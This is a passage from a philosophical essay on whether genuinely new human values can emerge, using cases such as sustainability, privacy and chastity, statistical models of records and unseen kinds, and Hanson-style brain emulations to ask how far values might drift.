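There is also a good case that sustainability is not a new value, and some of it comes from van de Poel and Kudina. They note that Plato and the Roman writer Columella worried about the effects of farming and mining on the earth, and that the term "sustainability" dates from 1713, when it referred to replenishing German forests. Even if no single older value can replace sustainability, several together might. Concern for people's welfare, the view that people not yet born count too, and new facts about soil, oceans and climate seem to justify most of what supporters of sustainability want.

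The test for means supports the same conclusion. If a society used up a mineral that nobody will ever need, without harming any living thing, few people would mind, even though the society couldn't do this forever. This suggests that people value sustainability mainly for what it protects. Some might object because they think nature should be left alone. They would be treating untouched nature as good in itself, but reverence for nature is also very old.

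The main change in the twentieth century was probably that many people combined these concerns under one name and applied them to the whole planet. This may have mattered a lot in practice. In the restatement test, the woman from the old town has every relevant fact and as much time as she needs, but real people have neither. Without the combined idea, they might never think to object to a profitable fishery that will collapse in two centuries. Still, the combined idea is a new way of organising old concerns, so it is a weak example of a new value.

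### Informational privacy

People used to think of privacy mostly in terms of space, such as having a room of one's own. Many now think of it in terms of information, and Van Der Weij and colleagues treat this as a change in the meaning of one value. One could argue that informational privacy is a new value. Someone who holds it would object to a company recording all her purchases and movements, while someone who cares only about her room would not, as long as the company never entered it. The two would disagree even if they knew the same facts.

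People before and after computers may share an underlying wish to control what others can find out about them. When most of that information was inside the house, walls and doors gave it a good deal of protection. Computers made walls less useful, and on this account people who wanted the same control had to ask for a new means to the same end.

The reaction to Google Glass also suggests that privacy is a single value with several sides. Google introduced these camera-equipped glasses in 2013 and promised wearers control over their data. The people around them were still uncomfortable in locker rooms, in cinemas and on dates. According to Van Der Weij and colleagues, people felt that the glasses intruded on their privacy even when they weren't collecting information. Part of the complaint was about shared space, so the meaning of privacy had moved partly back toward that concern.

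A related case is the "right to be forgotten", which European law established in 2014. It lets people demand the removal of online material that misrepresents them. Van de Poel and Kudina discuss it mainly as the adaptation of an old value, but concede that one could also call it a new value or just a new balance between old ones. A British law of 1974 already allowed people to ignore some criminal convictions after a period of rehabilitation.

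### Chastity and the contraceptive pill

Chastity raises the question of whether a society can lose a value. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes an older sexual morality in Western countries, in which sex outside marriage was wrong, and chastity and modesty were important virtues, especially for women. The share of Americans who thought that premarital sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s.

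Hopster and colleagues call this a technomoral revolution, meaning a moral revolution in which technology plays a noteworthy part. The technology was contraception, above all the pill, which became available in the early 1960s. Values and technology influenced each other. The campaigner Margaret Sanger's organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick helped pay for the research because they wanted women to have more control over their lives. The pill then separated sex from pregnancy more reliably than earlier methods, which made it less risky for people who already wanted a freer sexual morality to act on that wish. As more of them did so, the old rules weakened.

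According to van de Poel's *Understanding value change* (2022), Dutch doctors were reluctant to prescribe contraceptives before the pill because the methods often failed and the doctors did not want to contribute to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable enough to remove that concern. Women could also take it for medical reasons, whether or not they planned to have sex, so using it was less of a taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were taking it. Many people's private values had begun to shift before the pill arrived, so it probably did more to spread the change than to start it.

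The pill also gave people new things to disagree about. Once couples could plan pregnancies, they became less willing to accept unplanned ones, which may be why the Dutch abortion rate hardly changed. Critics complained that women often bore all the responsibility for contraception, as well as the side effects. There was much less reason for this complaint before women had a reliable method they could be responsible for. But it appeals to fairness, an old value, so technology can create a new moral concern without creating a new value.

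Chastity might have been only a means of avoiding pregnancy outside marriage, and people might have dropped it when they found a better one. This fits when attitudes changed, but it doesn't explain why the older morality also condemned homosexual relationships, which carried no risk of pregnancy. Sexual restraint was also more than a precaution for some people, who argued that sex was legitimate only if it could produce children.

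It is also doubtful that chastity has been lost. In the American figures, a large minority did not say that premarital sex was "not wrong at all", and a value can survive even in people who disown it. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz describes Masha, who has given up the religious Judaism of her childhood but still plans her week around the Sabbath and asks herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her old life, because the way she divides up her options affects what she does. People who reject chastity may likewise still sort sexual behaviour into categories that matter only if chastity matters.

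Even the complete loss of a value would be little evidence about whether new values can appear. If people stopped valuing chastity, a list of everything they used to value would still include it, with a weight of zero. But the list would omit any value that appeared later, as the old questionnaire does in the weights example.

### Lewis's argument that nobody can invent a value

The writer C. S. Lewis thought that wholly new values were impossible. In *The Abolition of Man* (1944), he uses the Chinese word *Tao* for the traditional morality that he believed civilisations have in common. He compares inventing a new value to "imagining a new primary colour" and says that the human mind can do neither.

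1. Facts alone never tell anyone what to do.
2. Instinct can't settle the matter either, because instincts conflict, and people need some further standard to decide which to obey.
3. So anyone who argues for a value must start from a value that she already accepts.
4. Every value that could serve as a starting point comes from the Tao.
5. Nobody has grounds for keeping one part of the Tao and rejecting another. If there is a duty to posterity, for example, there is an equally binding duty to parents.
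6. So a supposedly new system of values consists of pieces of the Tao taken out of context, and has no authority except what it gets from them.

Lewis thought morality could develop. He compared the Tao to a tree that grows new branches as circumstances change, and he objected to people who try to replace it from outside. He would presumably have regarded sustainability as one of these branches, since he counted the duty to posterity as part of the Tao.

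The first three steps are about how people justify values, but people get most of their values from their parents, habit and experience rather than from arguments. If van de Poel and Kudina are right that a value can grow out of unease, someone could come to hold a value that she could not have argued for beforehand. Lewis might reply that she would have no good reason to hold it. That may be true, but a claim about which values people ought to hold doesn't settle which ones they will hold.

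Step 4 is hard to assess because it is unclear what the Tao contains. If it includes everything people have ever valued, every starting point comes from it until somebody values something else. If it is a definite list, one would have to check whether anyone has held a value outside it. Lewis gives examples of the Tao in an appendix, but examples of what people have valued can't rule out further values. He also regards values as objective, so he could say that people discovered the Tao rather than invented it. But then they might discover more of it, and a newly discovered value would change their lives as much as an invented one.

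Step 5 seems doubtful too. Someone can accept duties to her children and deny any duty to her parents without contradicting herself, even if she can't defend the difference. But the claim about invention doesn't really depend on this step, since steps 3 and 4 already imply that every argument for a value starts from the Tao.

Lewis was writing about the human mind, and his comparison with colour may even count against him when it comes to other kinds of mind. Humans normally have three kinds of colour receptor in their eyes, while many birds have four and can probably see colours we can't picture. If values depend on how a mind works in anything like the way colours do, a different mind might hold values that no human could have invented.

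### Lists of possible values

Danaher makes a weaker claim than Lewis. He thinks moral philosophers have already given us a rough idea of what could appear on any list of goods: pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, knowledge, friendship, beauty, education, health, money, family, food "and so on". Future value systems would then consist mostly of familiar goods, though perhaps in new combinations.

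Hopster replies that history looks more open-ended than this. People have come to see moral importance in some things and stopped seeing it in others. In England, for example, birth outside marriage carried a heavy moral stigma until the early twentieth century and now carries almost none. Morality often develops in response to the problems a society faces, so new problems may lead to new values. If so, a list of values drawn from today's philosophy would be too narrow. Hopster prefers to ask how strongly people moralise a given practice, and expects the answer to change.

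Hopster makes Danaher's list sound more fixed than it is, since Danaher calls it rough and elsewhere counts adding a good as one kind of value change. Of Hopster's examples, only sustainability bears directly on whether the list can grow, because privacy is probably a reinterpretation, and chastity and the stigma of illegitimacy are losses. A problem Hopster doesn't mention is that the list includes the satisfaction of desires, which covers anything that anyone might ever want. If somebody came to desire silence for its own sake, the list would already have room for it, so the list can't show that future goods will be familiar ones.

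Psychologists have proposed more definite lists. According to moral foundations theory, human moral psychology has five basic dimensions (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and perhaps a sixth, liberty. Danaher suggests that these dimensions might set an important limit on human values. He makes a similar suggestion about morality as cooperation, a theory developed by Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, in which every moral system combines solutions to seven basic problems of cooperation, such as how to help relatives, return favours and divide disputed goods. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values that are supposed to be universal. Van de Poel points out that it allows only for changes in the importance of these ten values, not for new ones.

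Moral foundations theory probably could not register a new value if one appeared. A researcher could, for example, file sustainability under care for future people, fairness between generations, or the sanctity of nature, and would probably find some support for each. A questionnaire written to measure the foundations might miss a value that fitted none of them. The best sign of such a value would be a strong moral reaction that people's scores on the foundations did not predict. Researchers could then add a foundation, as some have done with liberty. But to show that the value was new rather than previously overlooked, they would also need comparable answers from before it appeared.

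Curry's theory has a different difficulty, because it defines morality as solutions to problems of cooperation. If people began to treat silence as sacred, but this helped nobody cooperate, the theory would not count it as a moral value. It could more easily include a value that solved an unfamiliar problem of cooperation, such as how an em should divide work and rewards among a thousand copies of herself. Researchers would have to decide whether this was an eighth problem or an unusual case of helping relatives.

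Van de Poel contrasts psychological theories such as Schwartz's with a sociological approach, in which values are shared ideas that people use to form and justify their preferences. This approach allows for new values, because a society can develop new shared ideas. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "value" means. As sustainability spreads, a sociologist could call it a new value and a psychologist could call it a new expression of old motives, without either being wrong about what happened.

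### Whether history contains a clear case

Neither sustainability nor informational privacy is clearly a new value in the strict sense, and chastity could at most be an example of a lost one. Sustainability comes closest, but it looks more like a combination of older concerns. There may be better cases elsewhere in history, but clear ones are probably scarce if the example philosophers of technology use most often is this debatable.

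One explanation is Lewis's view that human beings can't acquire wholly new values. Another is that they can but rarely do. A third is that the restatement test is too generous, so that a clever enough critic could reduce any value to older ones.

The origin of familiar values makes this last possibility hard to dismiss. Our distant ancestors included animals with no notion of honesty or justice, so these values must have appeared at some point. If they were new, then new values are possible, although the minds that held them were changing at the same time and we have no records of the process. If they were not new, they must reduce to things those animals already cared about, such as food, safety and company. In that case, the claim that no new values can appear would rule out very little, since it would allow future values to differ from ours as much as Immanuel Kant's differed from an early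 mammal's.

Values could also change greatly without anyone introducing a new one. Even if each generation only slightly reinterprets the values it inherits, the changes can add up, and the last version of a value could have nothing in common with the first. That last version would be new compared with the original, though not to the people who passed it on. So even a complete history with no clear case of invention would not show how far values can change. That would also require a reason to think that reinterpretation can change them only so far.

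## What past cases can show when unseen values are possible

Nobody has found a rule that stops people from reinterpreting their values beyond some point. A long list of past changes might still make a limit likely, but the list of large changes is short, so it matters how much anyone can infer from so few cases.

### The chance of a record

The calculation with Hanson's transitions gave a 1/(*n* + 1) chance that the next change will be larger than all *n* past ones. It treated the changes as independent draws, but *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) attributes the result to symmetry. The changes only have to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same sizes is equally likely.

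Morris's two great transitions give a 1/3 chance that the next transition will be larger than both, while a historian who counted ten moral revolutions would get a 1/11 chance that the next will be larger than all ten. The chance depends on how finely people divide up history and on what counts as the next case. The 1/3 applies to the next change as basic as a new source of energy, which may be centuries away, while the next moral revolution could come much sooner.

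The physicist Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that the chance of a record is the same whether large changes are common or rare. In a list of ten changes in random order, about three set a record, including the first, which always does. Someone who treated the largest change so far as a limit would have had to raise that limit about twice.

So the past maximum is not a strict limit, even if the process stays the same. If sizes can vary continuously, every record eventually falls. A record set during ten changes has an even chance of surviving the next ten and a one-in-ten chance of surviving the next ninety. The chance of survival shrinks so slowly that the average wait for a new record is infinite, and Krug concludes that people can predict records only with hindsight.

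How far a new record is likely to exceed the old one depends on how the sizes of changes are distributed. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution, in which large changes quickly become rare. As *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) notes, the amount by which changes exceed any threshold then follows the same distribution as the sizes themselves. If the average change has size 1, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, whether the old record was 3 or 30. Suppose instead that the chance of a change larger than *x* is 1/*x*, for any *x* above 1. Half of all new records are then at least twice as large as the old one. After *n* changes, the chance that the next one is a record is 1/(*n* + 1) under both distributions, so it can't be used to tell which one applies.

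The formula fails if the order of the changes matters. Krug describes a model of Olympic records in which each Games draws on a larger population than the last. The chance of a record is then the number of new competitors divided by the number who have ever competed. If the population grows by 8% between Games, the chance settles at about 7% instead of falling towards zero. Real Olympic records were broken more often than this, so population growth can't fully explain them. For values, the competitors would be societies whose values change independently. If their number doubled every period, as it might for a while if people could copy minds, the chance of a new record would stay near one half.

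A trend has a similar effect. In one case that Krug discusses, the long-run chance of a record is 1 − e^(−*c*/*b*), where *c* is how much each change tends to exceed the one before and *b* measures the random scatter around that trend. If *c* is a tenth of *b*, the chance levels off at about 10% as changes accumulate. Sizes could also become more varied without any trend in the smallest ones. Suppose they are spread evenly between zero and a maximum that rises in proportion to the number of changes so far. The hundredth change then has about a one in eight chance of being a record, compared with one in a hundred if the order doesn't matter.

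The order of changes can also support a limit. If the range of sizes shrinks over time, records can stop altogether, as one would expect if values were converging or approaching lock-in. In principle, historians could count past records to see whether the order matters, without knowing how the sizes are distributed. But ten changes are too few to test this well, and there is still no agreed way to measure their sizes.

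### Values seen only once

A change could introduce an unfamiliar value without being especially large. Estimating how likely this is resembles estimating the chance that the next animal a biologist catches will belong to a species they haven't seen. Biologists usually use the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of animals caught.

In an invented example, a historian records the most prized value in each of 40 societies. Honour comes first in 12, piety in 9, wealth in 4, learning in 3, courage in 2 and beauty in 2. Each of the remaining 8 has a top value that no other society in the sample shares. The estimated chance that the next society's top value will be new to the list is 8/40, or 20%.

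This works because each society can be set aside in turn and compared with the other 39. Someone who had studied only those 39 would find the chief value new for the 8 societies whose chief value appears only once. If the next society comes from the same population, its chief value should be new about as often.

The estimate doesn't measure how different an unseen value would be from those already on the list. The historian would get 20% whether the eight rare values were slight variations on honour or completely baffling. The estimate also depends on how the historian sorts values into kinds. A critic who applied the restatement test generously might count all eight as forms of honour, piety and the other kinds, and the estimate would fall to zero. And a value missing from the sample may be common elsewhere, so a 20% chance of meeting a value outside the list doesn't mean a 20% chance of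 meeting one that no society has ever held.

Small samples make the estimate unstable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. Three of its answers appear only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. If two of those three had matched, only one answer would have appeared once, and the estimate would have been 1/15, or about 7%. They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards one half, the value that represents the most uncertainty, and moves it further when answers that appear only once make up more of the sample. This made the results steadier in their experiments, but an estimate close to one half would mainly reflect how little evidence the sample provides.

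Predictions are harder to make further ahead. The related Good–Toulmin estimate predicts how many new kinds will turn up in further observations. For a second sample as large as the first, the estimate is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. The historian would expect 6 new values in the next 40 societies. For a second sample *t* times as large as the first, one first multiplies the number of kinds seen *k* times by *t* to the power *k*. For the next 80 societies, *t* is 2, and the estimate is minus 3,584 new values. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the method works well only up to *t* = 1. Better methods avoid such absurd results, but a short record is still a poor basis for predictions about a much longer future.

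The cases also have to be independent, but societies copy one another. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that the Good–Turing estimate can be badly biased when each observation tends to repeat the one before. Suppose every society in the historian's sample had founded a colony that inherited its chief value, and the sample included all the colonies. Each value would then appear at least twice, and the estimate would be zero even if thousands of values remained unseen. Many real societies inherited their values from the same religions and empires, so counting them as separate cases could make unseen values look rarer than they are.

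Even with independent cases, different methods can give very different answers. Zabell (1991), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, explains that the classical theories of induction assume a fixed list of kinds that might turn up. Laplace's rule, for instance, in effect adds one imaginary sighting to each kind on the list. In 1838, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan modified Laplace's approach to allow for unknown kinds. The simplest version adds one more place on the list for "something new". The historian has 40 observations, 14 known values and one such place, so the chance of something new is 1/55, or about 2%, less than a tenth of the Good–Turing figure from the same data. Good–Turing is usually the more sensible choice here, since De Morgan's extra place ignores how many values appeared only once. But *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no method can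 reliably estimate the chance of an unseen kind to within a given percentage of its true value without some assumption about how common the different kinds are.

All these methods assume that future cases come from the same population as past ones. A biologist who has caught thousands of fish in a lake can estimate the chance that the next fish from the lake will be a new species, but can't use those counts to estimate the chance for a fish from the sea. Future human societies might be similar enough to past ones for these methods to apply. Groups of ems who share memories and can copy themselves would probably be a new population, and a larger sample of human societies wouldn't make the methods apply to them.

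### Values that wander and values that are pulled back

Statisticians can also model changes in values over time as a random walk. Suppose that each generation moves a society by a random amount along a single scale, such as how much it favours equality over hierarchy. The steps are independent, average zero and have a typical size of σ. Because many steps cancel out, the typical distance from the starting point after *t* generations is σ√*t*, which grows more and more slowly but without limit. After 100 generations, the society is typically about 10σ from where it began, although it could be 100σ away if every step were of typical size and in the same direction.

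If the sizes of changes are independent, a record-sized change doesn't make another more likely. But if values follow a random walk, a society that has just become more egalitarian than ever before needs only one more step in the same direction to set another record. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) gives the chance of this as one half for a symmetric walk. A society's extreme position is therefore a poor reason to expect it to turn back, unless something is pulling it back.

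Now suppose that something pulls the society back toward a central position, more strongly the further away it moves. The strength of the pull, θ, is the share of the remaining distance that it would remove per generation if it kept working at its initial rate. Each generation, random steps add σ² to the variance (the square of the typical distance from the centre), while the pull removes 2θ times the current variance. These effects balance when the variance is σ²/(2θ), so the long-run spread around the centre is σ/√(2θ).

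This spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the pull, so making the pull 100 times weaker makes the spread 10 times wider. The table shows the typical distance from the centre for a society that starts at the centre, with σ = 1.

| Strength of pull (θ) | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
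| 0 (free walk) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 31.6 |

If the pull were strong, values would stay within a narrow range for a thousand generations. The inference that they would remain there would seem very convincing, and it would be right for as long as the pull lasted. If the pull then fell to 0.005, the old range would soon be a poor guide to future values, even if the random steps were no larger than before. How far future values could move therefore depends partly on what caused the pull in the past and whether the same cause would still act on other kinds of mind.

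After ten generations, the typical distance is 3.1 with the weak pull and 3.2 with the free walk, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. Four decades of surveys cover less than two generations. They might reveal a very strong pull, but they can't show whether a weak one will eventually limit how far values move. Historical evidence covers much longer periods, but historians can only roughly estimate past societies' values.

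Even a strong pull towards the centre only makes distant values unlikely. If the random steps follow a normal distribution, a society spends about 5% of its time more than two standard deviations from the centre, and no distance is impossible. The centre might also move. In Morris's theory, each source of energy favours its own values, so in this model the centre would jump whenever the energy source changes. How tightly farming societies clustered around their centre would then be little help in predicting the next one.

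Emulated minds could also change faster. In a free walk, taking a thousand times as many steps per year widens the typical distance over the same calendar period by √1,000, or about 32 times. In a pulled walk, faster change doesn't by itself remove the limit on long-run spread, but the size of that spread depends on what speeds up. If the random steps and the pull both speed up a thousandfold, the spread stays the same and values reach it sooner. If only the steps speed up, perhaps because the pull comes from contact with slower biological humans, the spread widens about 32 times.

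### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Drawing a random walk on a scale requires knowing what the scale measures, but a society might come to care about something for which nobody yet has a scale. This ignorance is more serious than not having seen a value in practice. Perhaps no society has treated silence as good in itself, but anyone who has thought of that possibility can give it a probability, which nobody can do for a value that nobody has imagined. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) argue that economists writing about uncertainty have mostly neglected such cases because they concentrate on outcomes that people can at least describe.

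Standard Bayesian reasoning cannot account for unseen values. A person starts with a complete list of possibilities and divides a total probability of 1 among them. When she learns something, she crosses out whatever it rules out and rescales the rest, so the list can only shrink. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) object that experience often makes the list longer. Before sailing, Columbus could have considered reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not discovering a new continent. They call this growing awareness.

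Karni and Vierø's theory describes how a forecaster's probabilities change when she learns of a new possibility. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to values becoming more egalitarian, 0.25 to their becoming more hierarchical and 0.25 to no great change. She then hears for the first time about groups of copied minds whose members sacrifice themselves for the group, and gives this possibility a probability of 0.2. Under the theory's rule, the older probabilities all shrink by the same proportion, to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so greater equality is still twice as likely as greater hierarchy. The rule doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility, which is 0.2 in this example.

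The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that the rule holds in general. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. Learning of special relativity, a theory they had never considered, changed how likely they thought those old options were relative to one another. Similarly, thinking about copied minds might convince the forecaster that people who run large groups of copies would want strict obedience, which would make greater hierarchy more likely relative to greater equality. In Steele and Stefánsson's view, the old ratios should stay the same only if the new possibility has no bearing on them.

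A forecaster could try to prepare for this by adding an entry to her list from the start for whatever she suspects she has left out. Steele and Stefánsson accept such an entry, which they call a subjective catch-all. They think an entry for every other way the world might be makes little sense, since nobody can grasp all of those. They apply the idea of a subjective catch-all to a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer the plan in every case she can describe and still reject it because she fears side effects that she can't describe. Someone deciding whether to allow brain emulation could reason the same way about its effects on values.

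Deciding how much probability the catch-all should get is harder. Karni and Vierø (2016) show how a person's choices could reveal how likely she thinks she is to discover something unimaginable, and how good or bad she expects it to be. Their method measures an opinion she already has. One forecaster could give unimagined values 1% and another could give them 50%, and both could be perfectly consistent. The Good–Turing estimate might help them agree about future human societies, but probably not about a new population of minds.

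Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn from the past which kinds of situation tend to surprise them, even though they can't know what the next surprise will be. They say surprises are more likely when a situation is new or complex, and their main example of both is radical technological change. When computers the size of small houses first exchanged information in the late 1960s, few people foresaw that their descendants would be able to look up most of human knowledge on a device that fits in a pocket. This history gives a forecaster a reason to assign some probability to values she can't describe, particularly if the future contains new kinds of mind.

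### Realistic possibilities

Hopster suggests asking whether most future value changes are realistic instead of assigning them probabilities. To be realistic, a change must not be ruled out by our background knowledge, and something must positively support it, such as a known mechanism that could bring it about or a historical precedent. Our background knowledge doesn't rule out Danaher's world in which the pleasure of scratching one's knees is the only good, but nothing positively supports it.

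Hopster distinguishes realistic possibilities, which we judge from what we know, from real ones, which could in fact develop from the present state of the world. What is realistic can change, since new circumstances can make a remote possibility close or a close one remote. The aim is for the list of realistic possibilities to match the real ones as closely as our knowledge allows.

Hopster treats it as an open question whether a value's long stability is good evidence that it will last. The answer may depend on whether the value has survived serious criticism from people with different points of view. A value that nobody ever challenged could be less secure than its history suggests. In the pulled walk, a society that stays near the centre because nothing has pushed it is hard to distinguish from one that returns after every push.

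The model for this approach comes from climate science. Climate researchers use large computer simulations to estimate how likely various outcomes are. In 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses this research for governments, judged it highly unlikely that the Atlantic current system that includes the Gulf Stream would collapse this century. Hopster thinks such a collapse probably still counts as a realistic possibility, and it would do enormous harm. For this reason, some climate researchers also write "storylines", physically consistent accounts of how events might unfold. Storylines have no probabilities attached and typically describe several dangers that combine.

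Hopster expects scenarios of this kind to be even more useful for values than for the climate, because value change probably depends more on historical accidents and is harder to predict. There may also be too many realistic value changes to examine them all. Designers should therefore first look for the changes that would do the most harm, then check whether those changes are realistic, and if so make the design easy to adapt. For example, a city that plans to install traffic cameras might start by asking what would happen if its government became much less tolerant of dissent. The cameras would help the police find protesters. Such changes have many precedents, so the city would have good reason to delete footage quickly.

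This is sensible advice for planning, but looking for harmful changes first would give an unbalanced picture of the future, which readers could easily mistake for a forecast. People today would also judge harm by their own values. A change they find dreadful might seem like progress to those who live after it, and planners who made that change harder to bring about would be taking one side in that disagreement.

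A value without precedent can pass Hopster's test if it could arise through a mechanism that scientists understand well and find plausible. The self-sacrificing groups of copied minds that Shulman describes have no close precedent in human history, but selection could produce them. Biologists understand quite well how selection can favour self-sacrifice among closely related insects, but nobody has observed selection doing this among copied minds. Whether the mechanism is understood well enough is a matter of judgement, and someone who applied the test strictly could exclude almost every unfamiliar value.

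A value that nobody has conceived can't pass the test, because nobody could describe a mechanism that leads to it. One could instead make the vaguer claim that some unforeseen value will appear, which is similar to a subjective catch-all, and look for precedents for that. Many past moral concerns were unforeseen, including sustainability and data privacy, but neither of these is clearly a new value in the strict sense. The precedents are therefore better evidence for further moral surprises than for wholly new values.

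The test can also exclude things that later happen. Early industrialists knew of no mechanism or precedent for burning coal to warm the whole planet, so global warming would have failed the test if they had applied it, even though their factories were contributing to it. Hopster's list of realistic possibilities is a good place to start planning, but values may still change in ways that aren't on the list, so it doesn't set a limit on how far they can change.

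The list could also grow very long if people gained more control over how minds work. The knee-scratching society fails the test today because nobody knows of anything that would bring it about. If engineers could choose exactly what an artificial mind treats as good, they could make one that valued only knee-scratching, and such a mind would become realistic as soon as someone had a reason to build it.

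## What has held human values together, and whether emulated minds would keep it

Nobody has yet been able to choose exactly what a mind treats as good. People get their values from their genes, their upbringing and the societies they depend on, and these influences may have kept human values within a range that other minds need not share. In the random-walk model, an influence can pull values back towards a centre, which limits how far they spread. It can also make each step smaller, but this only delays the spread if nothing pulls values back.

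### Five restraints on human values

People in all past societies had much the same genes, and so much the same capacity for hunger, fear, affection and shame. Hanson's history of foragers and farmers gives some evidence that this shared nature pulls values back. Humans evolved as foragers, and it took strong pressure to conform, backed by religion, to make them live like farmers. As wealth made people less afraid of the dangers that gave this pressure its force, the pressure weakened and they drifted back toward forager values. Rich elites in farming societies had often already returned to forager-like habits in leisure, art and sex.

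The pull toward foragers' values can't have been very strong, since social pressure kept farmers away from them for thousands of years. Genes may also set an outer limit on values, for instance by making it impossible for a whole society to be indifferent to pain. But we can't learn from history where that limit lies, or how values would change if the genes that shape them were very different, because those genes have probably changed little since farming began.

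People also depend on one another for food, protection and help with children. Foragers enforced rules against bullying, bragging and hoarding meat, so anyone who openly valued dominance would have struggled to keep allies. Hanson notes that values such as humility and dependability are more common today in places where people grow more rice, face more disease or have farmed for longer. These conditions may have made cooperation more necessary, though other explanations are possible. Dependence on others probably limits what a whole society can value, because a group whose members don't care about cooperation will break up. But the limit is loose, since egalitarian bands and slave-owning empires both managed to cooperate. It is even looser for individuals, who can reject their neighbours' values and still live off their neighbours' work.

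Each generation of children has to learn its society's values. The panel studies suggest that most adults keep the dispositions they formed before adulthood, which slows change. Childhood may also slightly limit which values can last. If children can't learn a value, or always abandon it when they grow up, it will disappear when the adults who hold it die, unless those adults win over other adults. Nobody seems to know how many possible values this rules out.

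Slow turnover of generations only delays change. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes succession as a major reason that values change, because people die and those who replace them often disagree with them. If people lived ten times as long, a given change might take ten times as long, but it could still go just as far.

Competition between groups can limit how far values change, at least for a time. Farming produced more food from the same land than foraging, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen this outcome. Foragers on some remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. This suggests that competition,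 more than preference, ended foraging elsewhere.

The limit shifts when technology changes what succeeds in competition, and it can also weaken. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and would help their economies. These restrictions may persist partly because technology now changes too fast for competition to weed out disadvantageous practices before the next change arrives.

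### How far brain emulation has come

Whole-brain emulation could affect all five restraints, but it is a long way off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. It might also match her values in familiar situations but not in new ones, so it would be weak evidence about how her emulation would behave.

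Researchers have mapped the connections in several adult fruit fly brains, but they have not yet recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on fish larvae. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

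A new map of the male fruit fly's nervous system led to a wave of online videos in 2026 of virtual flies that appeared to play computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose source Mineault could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the fly in the best-known video had learned only one track of the game. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away. AI has already helped to make brain maps much cheaper, so it could make emulation possible sooner.

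### What copying would do to the restraints

An emulated mind would begin with nearly all of one person's values, emotions and memories. That person's genes would have no further effect, but the software would reproduce the brain they helped to build. Human nature would therefore continue to influence the emulated mind's values as long as nobody altered the part of the software that produced that influence.

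She would still depend on others, since somebody has to pay for her hardware, energy and cooling. But she might depend mostly on copies of herself. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan and expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families. Many human rules, such as those against hoarding, protect people from others whose interests differ from theirs. A clan might need fewer such rules among its members but still need them with other clans.

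Childhood would almost disappear, because one emulated mind could grow up and learn a trade, and a million copies could then use what she had learned. Values could last even if children couldn't learn them. If someone managed to write a strange value into a single adult mind, copying could spread it. But children also create new values when they misunderstand or reject what their parents teach them, and a society with very few children would lose much of that.

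Turnover among ems could become much faster or stop. In Hanson's scenario, ems can afford to save a copy of themselves every five minutes of their own experience. Shulman points out that ems could agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved mind, so that their values would not have time to drift. For example, a police force restored from the same file every morning would keep the same values for as long as the file lasted.

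Competition would still operate, and it could work far more quickly. If one kind of em made 10% more copies of itself than its rivals in each round of copying, and the copies inherited its values exactly, its numbers relative to theirs would grow by 10% per round. It would go from one in a million to half the population in about 145 rounds. That would take about 3,600 years if each round lasted a human generation of 25 years, but less than five months if each round lasted a day. How far em values moved would then depend mainly on which minds the competition favored and how much anyone could alter those minds.

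### Hanson's forecast

Hanson assumes that minds remain hard to alter, because engineers copy brains without understanding them well and so can make only a limited set of useful changes. He also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when the first emulated minds arrive. This last assumption now looks unlikely, because other AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. If very capable AI comes first, it might also help engineers understand brains well enough to alter them heavily, and then the first assumption would fail too.

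Ems in the forecast can run at anywhere from a millionth to a million times human speed, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. There are many billions of them, perhaps trillions, but most are copies of the thousand or so people best suited to em jobs, so an average clan of copies would have many millions of members. The em economy doubles about once a month. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, though to most ems it would seem like several thousand years.

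Choosing a thousand people from eight billion could change values considerably without producing any value outside the human range. Suppose productivity is normally distributed and the market picks the thousand most productive people. They would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. If love of work has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, they would average about one standard deviation (0.2 × 5.3) above the mean in love of work, so the typical em would love work more than about 85% of people do.

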